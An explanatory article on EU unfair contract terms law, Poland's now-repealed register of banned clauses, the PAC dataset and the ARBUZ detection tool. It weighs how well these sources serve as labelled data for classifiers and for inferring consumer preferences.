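# Machine-readable corpora of unfair contract terms and enforcement decisions

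## Unfair contract terms and the problem of inferring preferences

Under European Union law, an unfair term is a clause in a consumer contract that the consumer had no chance to negotiate and that, contrary to good faith, shifts the balance of rights significantly against the consumer. Such a clause does not bind the consumer. Legislators, courts, regulators and consumer lawyers have marked thousands of clauses as unfair, and researchers have gathered many of these judgments into corpora of contracts or clauses, each with a label such as "fair", "potentially unfair" or "void". Researchers have mostly used the corpora to train software that finds suspect clauses in new contracts. The labels may also be relevant to the problem, in economics and artificial intelligence, of inferring what people want from what they do when they sometimes choose badly.

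Someone who installs a mobile game from Rovio and taps "I agree" accepts a licence agreement that excludes the company's liability, "to the extent permitted by law", for damages for personal injuries, whether or not anyone had warned Rovio that such damage was possible. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018), a study of online terms of service, graded this clause as clearly unfair.

An observer who sees only her tap cannot tell whether she was content to give up a claim to compensation or did not know she was being asked to. She may have read the sentence and decided that a phone game is unlikely to hurt anyone. She may never have opened the document, as most people do not. Perhaps she read the clause, disliked it, and tapped anyway because she would otherwise have had to go without the game. Or she may have ignored it because she knows some law and knows that it cannot be enforced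 against her.

### The test in Directive 93/13

A court reviewing the clause must instead decide whether it is unfair. Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the detriment of the consumer. This definition does not require a finding about what the consumer understood.

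A term always counts as not negotiated if the trader drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance. A trader who claims that a term was negotiated has to prove it, and negotiating one clause does not exempt the rest of a standard form from the unfairness test. Even a renegotiated term may count as not negotiated. In Ibercaja Banco (2020), a Spanish bank and a borrower had agreed to lower the minimum interest rate, or "floor", on her mortgage. According to *Unfair Terms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of its own case law, the new clause could itself be non-negotiated, and the Spanish court had to check whether the borrower had really been able to influence it. Consumers have little or no influence over app terms, so there is little to check. This part of the test depends on influence, so a consumer who reads and understands every line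 still has a non-negotiated contract.

Good faith is vaguer, and the Council of the European Communities described it in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a directive's purpose, as an overall evaluation of the interests involved. A court looks at the bargaining strength of the two sides, whether the consumer had some inducement to agree, and whether the trader supplied the goods to her special order. A trader meets the requirement by dealing "fairly and equitably" with a customer whose legitimate interests he has to take into account. Inducement also matters when inferring preferences from choices, because a customer who accepts a harsher clause in return for a discount gives better evidence of what she wants than one who just taps "agree".

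A court needs a baseline to find an imbalance, and the Court of Justice of the European Union supplied one in Aziz (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. The national court works out which rules would apply if the parties had agreed nothing on the point, and then how much worse off the clause leaves the consumer. In Constructora Principado (2014), a builder's contract made the buyer of a home pay a municipal tax on the rise in land value and the cost of connecting the home to water and drainage, both of which the seller owed by law. The Spanish court asked whether these sums had to be significant relative to the value of the whole transaction. The Court of Justice answered that they did not, because a sufficiently serious impairment of the buyer's legal position was enough, and an extra obligation that national law did not provide for could amount to one. The label "unfair" therefore means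 that a clause leaves the consumer with a weaker legal position than national default rules would, and it is a poor guide to how much she lost or would have minded.

The test is one-sided because it requires detriment to the consumer, so a clause that heavily favours the consumer passes. In Banco Santander (2018) the Court explained that the Directive aims less to ensure an overall balance between the parties than to prevent an imbalance that harms consumers.

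Article 4 also requires courts assessing a term's fairness to consider the nature of the goods or services, the other terms, and all the circumstances at the time the parties made the contract. Lippi and colleagues give the example of a term that lets either party end the contract at will. It may be fair in one service but unfair in another where the consumer would lose her purchased apps or her email address.

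An Annex makes the general test more concrete by listing seventeen types of clause that courts may regard as unfair. The list is only indicative, so a court can find a listed clause fair or an unlisted one unfair. The first entry covers terms, such as the Rovio sentence, that exclude or limit liability for a consumer's death or injury. Other entries cover automatic renewal with an unreasonably early deadline for objecting, changes to the contract without a valid reason, and obstacles to legal action. The Court of Justice applied the entry on legal action in Océano Grupo (2000). Buyers of encyclopaedias had accepted a clause that sent every dispute to the courts of Barcelona, where the sellers had their principal place of business and none of the buyers lived. The Court reasoned that when the sum in dispute was small, the cost of appearing there might lead a consumer to give up her defence.

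Only one of the seventeen entries, point (i), comes close to describing a mistake. It covers terms that irrevocably bind a consumer who had no real opportunity to become acquainted with them before the contract. The other entries describe what a clause does, whatever the consumer knew about it.

Under Article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, so the woman with the game could still sue over an injury. The rest of the contract remains in force if it can survive without the term.

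### Prices and other core terms

Article 4(2) exempts terms from the fairness test if they define the contract's main subject matter or concern the adequacy of the price, as long as their wording is plain and intelligible. Lawyers often call these core terms. The recitals give insurance as an example. Terms that clearly define the insured risk are exempt because the insurer took the limits of that risk into account when calculating the premium.

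Two disputes over loans in Swiss francs show how hard the line is to draw. In a Hungarian case, the bank converted the loan into francs at its buying rate and calculated the repayments at its selling rate. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the gap between the rates could not count as a price for a service, because the bank supplied no currency exchange. It left the Hungarian court to decide whether the clause laid down an essential obligation of the loan. In Andriciuc (2017), Romanian borrowers with incomes in lei had to repay in francs and carried the whole exchange risk. The Court held that this obligation was part of the contract's main subject matter, so a judge could review its fairness only if the bank had failed to word it plainly.

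Because of the exemption, unfairness labels miss a large class of bad bargains. Paying far too much is probably the most familiar bad bargain, but under the Directive a clearly worded price is never unfair for being too high. Some national laws go further, and in a case involving the savings bank Caja de Madrid (2010), the Court accepted that a member state may let its courts review core terms even when the wording is clear.

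### Blacklists, grey lists and two kinds of review

The Directive sets a minimum, and member states may protect consumers more strictly, for instance with lists of their own. Clauses on a blacklist are always void, while those on a grey list may be unfair, depending on an assessment. In a comparison, SECO, the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, counts the Directive's Annex as a grey list and finds one blacklist and one grey list in the German Civil Code.

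Section 309 of the Code is the blacklist. Among other terms, it bans standard terms that exclude or limit liability for injury to life, limb or health caused by the trader's negligence. If a term plainly does this, a German court does not weigh the interests involved. Section 308 is the grey list. For example, a clause that lets the trader change the promised service is ineffective unless the customer can reasonably be expected to accept the change, given the trader's interests. The distinction between the lists is not always sharp, because some bans in section 309 also require judgment. The section sets some fixed limits, such as a two-year ceiling on the initial term of many subscriptions, but it also bans lump-sum damages that exceed the loss one would normally expect.

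An injury exclusion is on a blacklist in Germany and on a grey list in the Directive. A 2011 amendment to the Directive added Article 8a, which requires member states to notify their stricter rules (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC*, consolidated text, 2022). The resulting table, on the European Commission's *Unfair contract terms directive* page, can help map such differences across Europe, but the Commission says it is incomplete and only a rough indication of national law.

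Contract clauses come under review in two ways. In individual control, a judge reviews a clause in one consumer's dispute, and may do so unprompted. Few consumers go to court, so Article 7 adds abstract control, which lets a consumer organisation or public authority challenge a standard clause without an individual dispute, before a court or an administrative body. Some authorities can also open a review themselves. In Invitel (2012), an abstract control case, Hungary's consumer protection authority sued a fixed-line telephone operator on the public's behalf after receiving many complaints. The operator had inserted a clause allowing it to charge customers retroactively for paying by money order, without specifying how it calculated the fee. Under Hungarian law, a declaration that the clause was invalid would cover every consumer whose contract with the operator contained it.

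The same wording can be judged differently in an individual dispute and in abstract control. In an individual dispute, the judge gives an ambiguous clause the reading most favourable to the consumer, which may make the clause harmless. Article 5 excludes this rule in abstract control. A label from an individual case may therefore depend on a consumer-friendly reading that was not applied in abstract control.

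### Where a label comes from

An assessment of a clause's fairness can come from a statutory list, a court, a regulator or a lawyer, ordered here from closest to the legislator to furthest.

A statutory list has the most authority but the least detail. Its entries describe types of clause, so someone still has to decide whether a particular clause fits.

Courts rule on the wording of particular clauses. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the general criteria but leaves national courts to decide whether a particular clause is unfair, so most judicial labels are national ones. Supreme courts occasionally reduce their case law to something close to a formula. Spain's Tribunal Supremo treats a non-negotiated default interest rate in a consumer loan as unfair if it exceeds the ordinary rate by more than two percentage points, and the Court of Justice found that the Directive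 does not preclude this. A spreadsheet could apply that rule to label loan contracts, but few other kinds of clause have such a convenient test.

In some countries a regulator decides whether a clause is unfair. In Poland, the President of UOKiK, the competition and consumer authority, declares standard clauses abusive by administrative decision and can impose a fine. According to UOKiK's *Abusive clauses*, such a decision applies only to the business that used the clause and the consumers who contracted with it on those terms. Before 17 April 2016, a specialised court made these rulings, and the clauses it found abusive went into a public register. Polish labels from 2015 and 2017 therefore come from different institutions.

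A lawyer's opinion that a clause is unfair is not legally binding, but it is the easiest kind of label to produce in quantity, since a research team can choose its contracts and mark every sentence. Lippi and colleagues graded clauses as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. They used the middle grade because only a competent institution can settle with certainty that a clause is unfair, and until it does, a lawyer's judgment may turn out to be wrong. They marked every clause that let a provider change its terms unilaterally as potentially unfair because, in their view, the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on such clauses, although the Annex gave grounds for suspicion.

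The rules on penalties reflect these differences in authority. Since 2022 member states have had to apply effective penalties for breaches, but Article 8b lets them limit penalties to cases where national law defines the term as unfair in all circumstances or the trader keeps using a term after a final decision against it in abstract control. A research team's grade of "clearly unfair" does not make a trader liable to a penalty.

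### What a choice leaves open

Suppose a program watches the woman with the game accept terms of this sort a hundred times. She might place no value on the right to sue, or she might value it a good deal and never notice when she signs it away. Both explanations predict that she will accept every time, so watching her accept more terms would not help the program choose between them. Researchers have also proved this formally. To choose, the program needs an assumption about which of her choices are mistakes, and that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the choices. Researchers who study preference inference call this a normative assumption.

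Unfairness labels seem to readily supply such assumptions. They come from outside the consumer's behaviour and apply to specific wording in contracts that traders offered. People with legal authority assigned many of them after hearing arguments from both sides. The labels also seem to identify the most important case here, the exploited error, in which a consumer accepts a clause she would have refused had she understood it, and the trader gains. No one appears to have trained a preference learner on these labels yet.

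The official rationale for the Directive gives the proposal some support but also exposes its main difficulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union says the system of protection is based on the idea that consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than traders, and so agree to terms whose content they cannot influence. Only the lack of knowledge leads to mistakes. A consumer who lacks bargaining power may understand a clause and sensibly accept it because refusing would leave her without a phone line or a mortgage. A program could correctly infer from the label that she would prefer the same contract without the clause, but it would be wrong to infer that she had made a mistake. The label does not record whether a consumer lacked knowledge or bargaining power.

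## Registers of clauses that courts have banned

Until April 2026, Polish law required UOKiK to keep a public register of the clauses that courts had declared unfair. An act of March 2000 introduced the register, and its first entry dates from 11 June 2002, according to *Rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych UOKiK wymaga pilnych zmian* (2014), a critique by the Polish think tank FOR. Ziętek's petition to keep the register going, *Petycja w sprawie przedłużenia funkcjonowania rejestru postanowień wzorców umowy uznanych za niedozwolone* (2025), gives an unofficial count of 7,786 entries. He attributed about 450 of them to banking, 240 to other finance and 150 to insurance, leaving nearly nine in ten in other sectors, including property, education, telecoms and energy.

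Many of the clauses are mundane. *Klauzule nie z tej ziemi*, a consumer article on ostroleka.pl, describes a gym whose owner accepted no liability for injuries during exercise. Rovio's game licence contained a similar clause. Other entries let a trader change an essential condition, such as the price of a flat, without letting the buyer withdraw from the contract.

### From lawsuit to entry

Under the old procedure, according to UOKiK's *Abusive contract terms*, anyone to whom a trader had offered the contract, or might offer it, could sue without having signed it. Consumer organisations, consumer ombudsmen and the president of UOKiK could also sue. The suit went to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection in Warsaw, known as SOKiK.

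Claimants had to quote the wording they wanted banned. In SOKiK's *XVII AmC 1449/12* (2012), an association objected to one sentence in the rules of an insurer's promotion. That sentence required every dispute to go to the court where the organiser had its seat. The encyclopaedia sellers in Océano had used the same kind of term. The Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (2013), the court of which SOKiK is a division, published the reasons in another case from 2012, in which an individual asked for a ban on one row of a fee table. Under that row, a customer who cashed in a policy during its first year paid a charge of 100% of the money in the account. A "clause" in this material may therefore be a full sentence or a table cell that makes little sense without its column headings.

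If the claimant won, the judgment quoted the unfair clause and forbade the trader to use it. Once the judgment was final, the court sent a copy to UOKiK, which added the clause to the register. Anyone who used a registered clause after that risked a fine of up to 10% of revenue.

On 7 May 2013 the Court of Appeal in Warsaw ruled that a clause on loan instalments calculated at a foreign exchange rate was unlawful because it fixed when the lender would set the rate but did not explain how. UOKiK registered the clause as entry 5743 on the basis of that judgment. Almost twelve years later, on 24 April 2025, a Warsaw court hearing an individual consumer's case cited the entry as evidence that similarly worded provisions were unlawful too. Ziętek cites the 2025 ruling to show that judges still used the register.

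Each entry held the text of the clause, the entry's number and date, the court, the date of the judgment, the case number, the names of the claimant and the defendant, the industry and the type of problem. Users could search by these fields. UOKiK relaunched the site in 2019 with the court's reasons for some clauses and a grouping that followed the Civil Code, according to beinsured.pl's *UOKiK updated the illegal clauses register* (2019). The reasons are valuable because an entry without them doesn't explain why the court banned the clause. None of the fields captured the rest of the contract, although Article 4 of the Directive requires courts to consider the other terms. The claimant might never have been a customer, so an entry often recorded a clause that a consumer might one day accept rather than one that a consumer had actually accepted.

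### Whether an entry binds other traders

Under the Polish Code of Civil Procedure, a judgment banning a contract clause took effect against third parties once the clause was entered in the register. Lawyers argued for years about whether these third parties included other businesses that used the same clause, such as a travel agency whose contract contained a sentence banned in another agency's contract.

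In 2014, FOR described a registered clause as one that could no longer appear in any consumer contract. UOKiK had long treated matching wording as a reason to act. In *Decyzja nr RLO 41 2007 z 25.07.2007* (2007), it opened proceedings against a sole trader over a clause identical to a registered one. The Supreme Court's case law was less clear. In 2003 the court dealt with a second claimant who sued the same trader as the first, over the same clause. Oponowicz (2014) pointed out in *Niedozwolone postanowienia wzorców umów zawieranych z konsumentami* that this case did not directly decide whether the extended effect of a judgment was limited to that trader.

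Whether an entry in the register binds everyone or only the trader who lost mattered to judges in practice, because claimants were filing so many suits. Strzelecki, in *Orzecznictwo sądów powszechnych w sprawach kontroli abstrakcyjnej postanowień wzorców umownych*, traces how courts between 2012 and 2015 came to reject suits over clauses that were already in the register. A second suit over the same words is pointless if the entry binds everyone, but it may be the only way to stop another trader from using them if the entry binds only the one who lost. The dispute also affects the data, since the register should hold one copy of each bad clause on the first view but will fill up with near-copies from different companies on the second. A researcher who splits such a list at random into training and test sets will put near-copies in both, which will make the software look better than it is.

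Seven judges of the Supreme Court returned to the question in a resolution of November 2015. In 2024 a court in Łódź, which Ziętek quotes, relied on that resolution when it held that an entry bound it in a consumer's own case. The court said an entry was binding only if the clause before it had the same legal content as the registered one and came from the same trader. Ziętek, who was arguing for the register, conceded that an entry against one company does not automatically make another company's clause unfair, though it makes the unfairness easier to prove.

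A Polish court had meanwhile referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Biuro podróży "Partner", a travel agency, faced a fine for using terms equivalent to registered ones, although it had taken no part in the proceedings that led to their registration. Both the Polish court and the European Commission doubted that this respected the agency's right to be heard. The Court ruled in December 2016 that EU law does not stop a country from treating the use of such terms as unlawful, provided the trader has an effective judicial remedy against both the finding that the terms are equivalent and the amount of any fine. *CJEU C‐119/15 / Judgment*, a case note by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), sets out this condition. The reviewing court must decide whether the terms are "materially identical" in all the circumstances of the case, particularly in their harmful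 effects on consumers.

*Effective judicial protection in unfair terms cases* (2016), a commentary published the next day, noted that the Court had departed markedly from its Advocate General, the adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The Court had accepted sanctions even where the registered clause came from a different factual context.

The second ruling, in a case two borrowers brought against mBank over a mortgage linked to the Swiss franc, went further. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 21 September 2023* (2023) allows national authorities to regard a non-negotiated term as unfair "merely by virtue of the fact" that its content is equivalent to that of a registered term. A court must still establish equivalence, which the trader can contest, but it can then skip the inquiry into good faith and imbalance. According to *Alternative terms on performance,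 average consumers... tune in to CJEU in mBank* (2023), the Court also expects the register to be transparent and up to date.

UOKiK's announcement, *An important judgment of the CJEU on the register of abusive clauses* (2023), uses "identical" where the ruling has "equivalent". The slip may matter little to a lawyer, but it matters to someone building software because a text search can find identical clauses, whereas recognising equivalent ones takes legal judgment. Two clauses can share nearly every word and have different effects, or share hardly any and do the same harm.

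One of the borrowers in the mBank case worked for the bank and knew the field, but the Court held that the bank still had to explain the contract's essential characteristics and risks. UOKiK went further and concluded that a clause cannot be unfair to some of the consumers who signed an agreement and fair to others. If so, the verdict on a clause does not depend on a consumer's expertise, and a label recording that verdict does not show how much the consumer knew.

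### The repeal of April 2026

Poland's register kept receiving new entries after 17 April 2016, when the country moved from court rulings to decisions by UOKiK's president, because suits filed before that date could still add to it. The last entries date from 2023, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych przestanie działać w kwietniu?* (2026), a newspaper report on the register's approaching end. The reform had extended the register for ten years, and its legal basis lapsed on 17 April 2026.

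UOKiK tried to prevent this by twice proposing a 20-year extension while the government was preparing a law to cut red tape, according to its January 2026 letter answering a petition (UOKiK, 2026). It argued that the register fitted the law's purpose because businesses could compare their contracts with the entries and see where they were at risk. The law passed in May 2025 without the extension.

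An unnamed source at the Ministry of Justice told Rzeczpospolita that they doubted the register's usefulness because nobody was updating it, searching it was not simple, and litigants who cited an entry went on to prove unfairness anyway. Krzysztof Witek, a lawyer, replied that the old clauses were just as unlawful as before and much easier to find in the register than in UOKiK's database of decisions, which starts in 2017. Ewa Rutkowska, another lawyer, said her team checked draft contracts against the register, though she agreed that searching it was not intuitive. The lack of updates matters less for a training set than for a legal reference, because a clause that a court banned in 2009 is still a usable example in 2026 if the law on that kind of clause has not changed.

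The register went offline when the deadline passed. Rzeczpospolita's *Rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych znika z sieci. Eksperci ostrzegają firmy* (2026) reported that the main reason was data protection, because UOKiK no longer had a legal basis for publishing the personal data in the entries. The site displayed a notice about technical work. The newspaper reported that the register would return within days as a knowledge base, without anything that identified the parties. Many companies and lawyers had saved copies before the deadline, and experts warned that keeping copies with names in them might breach EU data protection law.

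The Łódź court considered itself bound because the same trader had written both clauses, and nobody can check that condition once the defendants' names are removed from the list. Researchers also lose the simplest way to keep one company's near-identical clauses from appearing in both the training and the test set. The remaining text and verdicts are enough to train a classifier, but testing it reliably is harder without the names.

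The European Commission's CLAB database collected decisions on unfair terms from the member states, but the Commission no longer runs it. France's Commission des clauses abusives, an advisory body, examines the standard contracts of a particular trade and recommends which kinds of clause businesses should remove, with reasons. Its recommendations are public but do not bind the courts. They describe types of clause, whereas a Polish entry reproduces the exact words that a court banned. To train software on the French material, someone must first find contract sentences that fit the descriptions and make a new legal judgment about each one.

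### The Polish Abusive Clauses dataset and ARBUZ

Polish researchers have released the Polish Abusive Clauses dataset, or *PAC* (Augustyniak, Tagowski, Sawczyn and colleagues, 2022), a corpus of 9,256 short texts, each labelled "abusive clause" or "safe contract provision". About 4,130 are labelled abusive, based on the published share for each label.

| Part of the dataset | Texts | Abusive | Safe |
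|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,284 | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Development (for tuning) | 1,519 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Test | 3,453 | 32.4% | 67.6% |

Safe texts make up 30% of the development set and 68% of the test set, so a program that called every text safe would reach those accuracies without having learned anything. Accuracy is therefore a weak measure here, and the dataset's creators also specify macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On the test set, this program gets an F1 of about 0.81 on the safe class and zero on the abusive one, so its macro F1 is only 0.40. This difference between the sets can also mislead anyone who tunes a model on the development set, where abusive clauses are more than twice as common.

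One passage labelled abusive, from a loan agreement, provides that letters and e-mails sent to the borrower's stated addresses count as delivered, and that the borrower must report a change of address to the lender in person. A lawyer might object to either provision or to the two together, since a borrower who moves away could miss a demand for payment that legally counts as delivered. The label applies to the whole passage and does not show what makes it abusive.

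It is also unclear whose judgment the label reflects. The dataset's description attributes the labelling to hired annotators and describes the texts as "found". It does not trace the abusive clauses to register entries, or explain where the safe ones came from or whether a lawyer checked them. This may not matter much for a language-processing benchmark, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use "safe" as evidence that a consumer lost nothing by agreeing, because the label might only mean that an annotator saw no problem.

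Later users of a register can blur its meaning further. *PAC* is a task in *Evaluation of Few-Shot Learning for Classification Tasks in the Polish Language* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models classify texts after seeing a few examples. Depending on the prompt, the model must decide whether a clause is fair, permitted or abusive. These questions are related but not equivalent, since a clause can be unfair before anyone has prohibited it. One prompt defines abusive clauses as terms in consumer contracts that the parties did not negotiate individually, and omits the criteria of good faith and imbalance. Nearly every standard term in Polish consumer contracts would be abusive under that definition, so a model that applied it literally would score badly.

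UOKiK has its own tool for finding suspect clauses, called ARBUZ. In autumn 2021, UOKiK held a competition, chose five projects in the first round, and gave first prize to the National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB), a research institute in Warsaw. Development ran from January to December 2022 and cost 1.45 million zlotys, partly paid from EU funds, according to OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*.

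ARBUZ first uses a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to find standard contract terms, and then extracts their text. The next component combines transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with search methods to pick out passages that may be abusive. In general, a transformer turns a passage into numbers that reflect its meaning, so a search can find stored clauses that resemble a new one even when the wording differs. This suits a register well because each suggestion can come with an earlier clause for an official to compare. Finally, ARBUZ drafts the official documents, but OPI PIB stresses that UOKiK's staff decide whether to intervene.

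An article on the website of the legal directory Chambers dates UOKiK's use of the tool to the beginning of 2023 and reports that it learned from the register "and other sources". The article reports no significant rise in the number of cases at that point. It predicts that the mBank ruling will make officials more mechanical, because they now have a legal argument against any clause that the software flags as equivalent to a registered one, where they used to give more weight to the contract as a whole. The forecast was aimed at business clients and had no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible. Software that measures similarity of text could replace a court's comparison of effects.

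OPI PIB, which developed ARBUZ, says the tool saves considerable time and money and that the European Commission has discussed using it more widely in the EU. The announcement includes no figures for how many unfair clauses ARBUZ misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

### Learning from banned clauses alone

The register recorded a clause only when a claim against it succeeded, so it contains thousands of unfair clauses but none that courts found fair. A program trained on the entries alone could reach perfect recall by flagging every sentence.

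Developers therefore have to get their fair examples elsewhere. The easiest method is to collect ordinary contracts and treat every clause that is not in the register as fair. Some of those clauses will be unfair but unchallenged. If 5% of 10,000 collected clauses are unfair, the training data will contain 500 unfair clauses labelled as fair. These are likely to be among the most instructive examples, since they resemble the registered clauses.

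A little probability shows when this method can still work. Write P(registered | x) for the chance that a clause with text x is in the register. Because courts register only clauses they have found unfair,

P(registered | x) = P(registered | unfair, x) × P(unfair | x).

A program trained to tell registered clauses from all others estimates the probability that a clause is registered, but the quantity of interest is the probability that it is unfair. If every unfair clause had the same chance c of being registered, the first probability would be c times the second. The program would then rank clauses correctly, and dividing its output by an estimate of c would give the probability that a clause is unfair.

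However, Polish claimants did not pick their targets at random. UOKiK regularly investigated particular sectors, including language courses, private schools, tourism, banks, cable television and gas supply, and took cases to court as a result. Suppose 20% of the unfair clauses in one sector reached the register, but only 2% in another. The program would then give scores of 0.10 and 0.01 to two clauses, one from each sector, that are each 50% likely to be unfair, because its scores would also reflect who was sued.

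The source of the fair examples can also cause a simpler error. If the banned clauses date mostly from before 2016 and the fair ones come from recent websites, a program can separate the two by their vocabulary. It would tend to flag an old clause about fax orders and accept a new one about app subscriptions, whether or not they were fair. It would still score very well on a test set with the same flaw.

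Even a sound classifier's flags are less reliable when fair clauses are far more common than in its test data. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unfair clauses and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. On a set with the proportions of the *PAC* test data, about 79% of its flags would be correct. In 1,000 clauses of which 50 are unfair, it would catch 40 and wrongly flag 95, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable to an official who has time to check each flag. But a program that treated every flag as proof that a consumer had made a mistake would be wrong more often than right. It would also be assuming that an unfair clause always means the consumer made a mistake.

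The most useful examples of fair clauses would be ones that resemble banned clauses but survived a challenge. Dismissed lawsuits contain some. Contracts that traders repaired after losing may contain more. For example, a lender that lost over a clause like the one in entry 5743 could have kept the sentence about when it sets the exchange rate and added another on how. The two versions would be almost identical, so a program could learn from the difference what the court had objected to. UOKiK's staff may also be producing examples whenever they review a passage that ARBUZ has flagged and decide not to pursue it, although an official can also drop a case for lack of time.

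## Regulators' enforcement decisions as data

An entry in the Polish register gave the wording of the banned clause and a few details of the lawsuit. A regulator's decision on a similar clause can also include how the trader sold the product, which version of the contract contained the clause, what fine the trader must pay, and what it owes customers who have already signed.

Some decisions order refunds. According to UOKiK's *Polski Prąd i Gaz ma zwrócić opłaty za rozwiązanie umów* (2020), a press release about an energy seller, the authority banned clauses on early termination fees and automatic renewal, fined the company just over 183,000 zlotys, and ordered it to repay the fees it had wrongly charged. A refund order shows that a company used a clause against people, which a register entry did not show.

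### A decision about heat pumps and solar panels

UOKiK's *Decyzja nr RŁO 4/2025* (2025) concerns Energia dla pokoleń, a Warsaw company that sells and installs heat pumps and solar panels. On 10 October 2025 the authority declared twelve of the company's standard provisions unfair. One let the company withdraw within 90 days if it turned out that it could not install the equipment on time. Another denied customers any claim if a heat pump used more electricity than the company had forecast. A third allowed the price to change if the roof was in poor condition.

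| Field | What the decision records |
|---|---|
| Clause | Exact wording, in places with words left out |
| Location | Template, section number, product, and the date from which each version applied |
| Verdict | Unfair under the Civil Code, with a ban on further use |
| Fines on the company | Eleven, from 395,070 to 767,564 zlotys, each tied to one or two provisions |
| Fines on managers | Three people, from 5,000 to 16,000 zlotys per fine |
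| Remedy | A notice to customers whose contracts contain the provisions, but no refund |
| Sales method | Contracts signed at the customer's property, at a meeting arranged by telephone |
| Company's average price and turnover | Removed from the public version |

Most of these fields could become columns in a dataset, but its compiler must first decide what each row represents. UOKiK numbered twelve provisions but quoted sixteen wordings, because the company's heat pump and solar contracts differed slightly and one clause had changed over time. The solar contract of January 2022 let the company install panels with up to 2% less capacity than promised, and a February 2023 version raised the margin to 4%. UOKiK banned both versions, which would be separate examples in a dataset with one row per wording. A dataset with one row per fine would have eleven rows for the whole decision.

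The fines are interesting because they vary in size, while most labels are only yes or no. The fine for the withdrawal clause is almost twice as large as those for two milder provisions, which excused the company in cases of force majeure and suspended its deadlines while it did extra work. All the fines are against the same company, so its wealth cannot explain the gap. Comparing fines across companies is harder because the legal maximum is 10% of turnover, and the public version of this decision omits the turnover. Fines are also punishments, so they may be a poor measure of what customers lost.

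UOKiK fined the managers for intentionally allowing the company to use the provisions, so the decision contains a finding about state of mind, but only on the trader's side. That finding alone does not establish an exploited error, which also requires a customer who misunderstood what she was accepting. A manager can knowingly keep an unfair clause in a contract that customers fully understand.

The company's Facebook posts, which UOKiK quoted, provide some indirect evidence about its customers. One post assured people that they did not need the faintest idea about solar power because the company would advise them. Another promised that they could be certain of their system's quality and efficiency. The contract, however, guaranteed neither the amount of electricity nor any financial benefit. Someone who had seen the second post and skimmed the contract could easily have believed the opposite.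 The posts are evidence of what the company wanted people to believe, but they do not establish whether any particular customer saw the second one.

UOKiK also compared the company's average price for a solar installation in 2023 with a market survey, in which prices ranged from about 2,500 to 5,800 zlotys per kilowatt. The company's average exceeded that range, but the public version omits the percentage by which it did so. A clearly worded price is an exempt core term, so a dataset built only from the twelve banned provisions would leave out what may have been the customers' largest loss.

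The decision could also mislead a program that searches it for its legal status. It includes the exact wording of a notice that the company must send to its customers after the decision becomes final. The notice ends by stating that the decision is final, which was not yet true when UOKiK wrote it.

In the same notice, the company must tell customers that the unfair provisions do not bind them, but that they may still rely on one if this is in their interest. The order does not require the company to record which customers choose to do so, although such a record would be good evidence of what those customers wanted from the contract.

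### Evidence of what consumers believed

In abstract control, the authority reviews the standard clause, so it need not establish what any customer thought it meant. Decisions about misleading sales practices come closer to addressing that question. UOKiK's report on its activities in 2025 describes a fine of nearly 105 million zlotys on the owner of the Biedronka supermarkets, which had promised shoppers "100% moneyback as a voucher" on certain products. Shoppers learned of the restrictions only after paying. In a case against T-Mobile, customers received bills for subscriptions they had not consented to. The operator agreed to refund them and pay 500 zlotys in compensation, according to UOKiK's summary of the year (2026).

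Cases like these give much better evidence of a mistake than a banned clause does, but the conduct in them is an advertisement or a billing practice, so there may be no unfair clause to label. Companies that have faced both kinds of decision are therefore useful. One is Polska Energia Grupa Kapitałowa, another seller of renewable energy systems. UOKiK banned clauses in its contracts in *Decyzja RŁO 8/2024* (2024) and later announced in *Clean energy and dirty practices* (2026) that the company had acquired customers through unfair practices. A researcher could join the two files and ask which of the banned clauses the salespeople had concealed or misdescribed. The result would describe a pattern of selling, but identifying the customers who were misled would require individual complaints or testimony.

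Figures for total losses are rarer. UOKiK estimates that consumers are entitled to at least 160 million zlotys as a result of its work in 2025, counting commitments by companies, preliminary investigations and informal letters. The estimate covers every kind of consumer case, so nobody could divide it among particular clauses.

### Databases of decisions and complaints

UOKiK publishes its decisions in a public online database. The clause decisions are PDFs in Polish, with companies' commercial secrets removed or replaced with a marker for protected information. Redaction also makes some related decisions hard to connect. In the heat pump decision, UOKiK notes that in May 2023 it had banned twelve clauses used by a business partner of the company, but the partner's name is missing, so a reader cannot easily check whether the two companies shared a template.

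The database is large but contains few clause decisions. UOKiK issued 900 decisions in 2025, of which 303 concerned mergers and only three concerned unfair clauses. Between 2020 and 2024 it issued 4,859 decisions of all kinds, according to its 35th-anniversary text (UOKiK, 2025). Finding the clauses first requires filtering out decisions on cartels, unsafe products and late payments. Extracting them is easier, because the opening part of a decision follows a fixed pattern: a numbered quotation, the template and section in brackets, then fines that refer back to the numbers. A fairly simple program could probably extract all of this, but the reasons, which contain the evidence about customers, are free prose.

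In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has long posted a web page for each of its consumer cases, with the complaint and the order or settlement attached as separate documents. The documents are easy to find and read, but readers have to search the text for any contract clause at issue. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, has published its enforcement actions in much the same way.

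The CFPB's complaint database is closer to a finished dataset. In 2024, anyone could download it as a table with one row per complaint and columns for the product, the problem, the company and the company's response. If the consumer agreed, the table also included her account of what happened. No column identified a contract clause, and the bureau did not verify every allegation.

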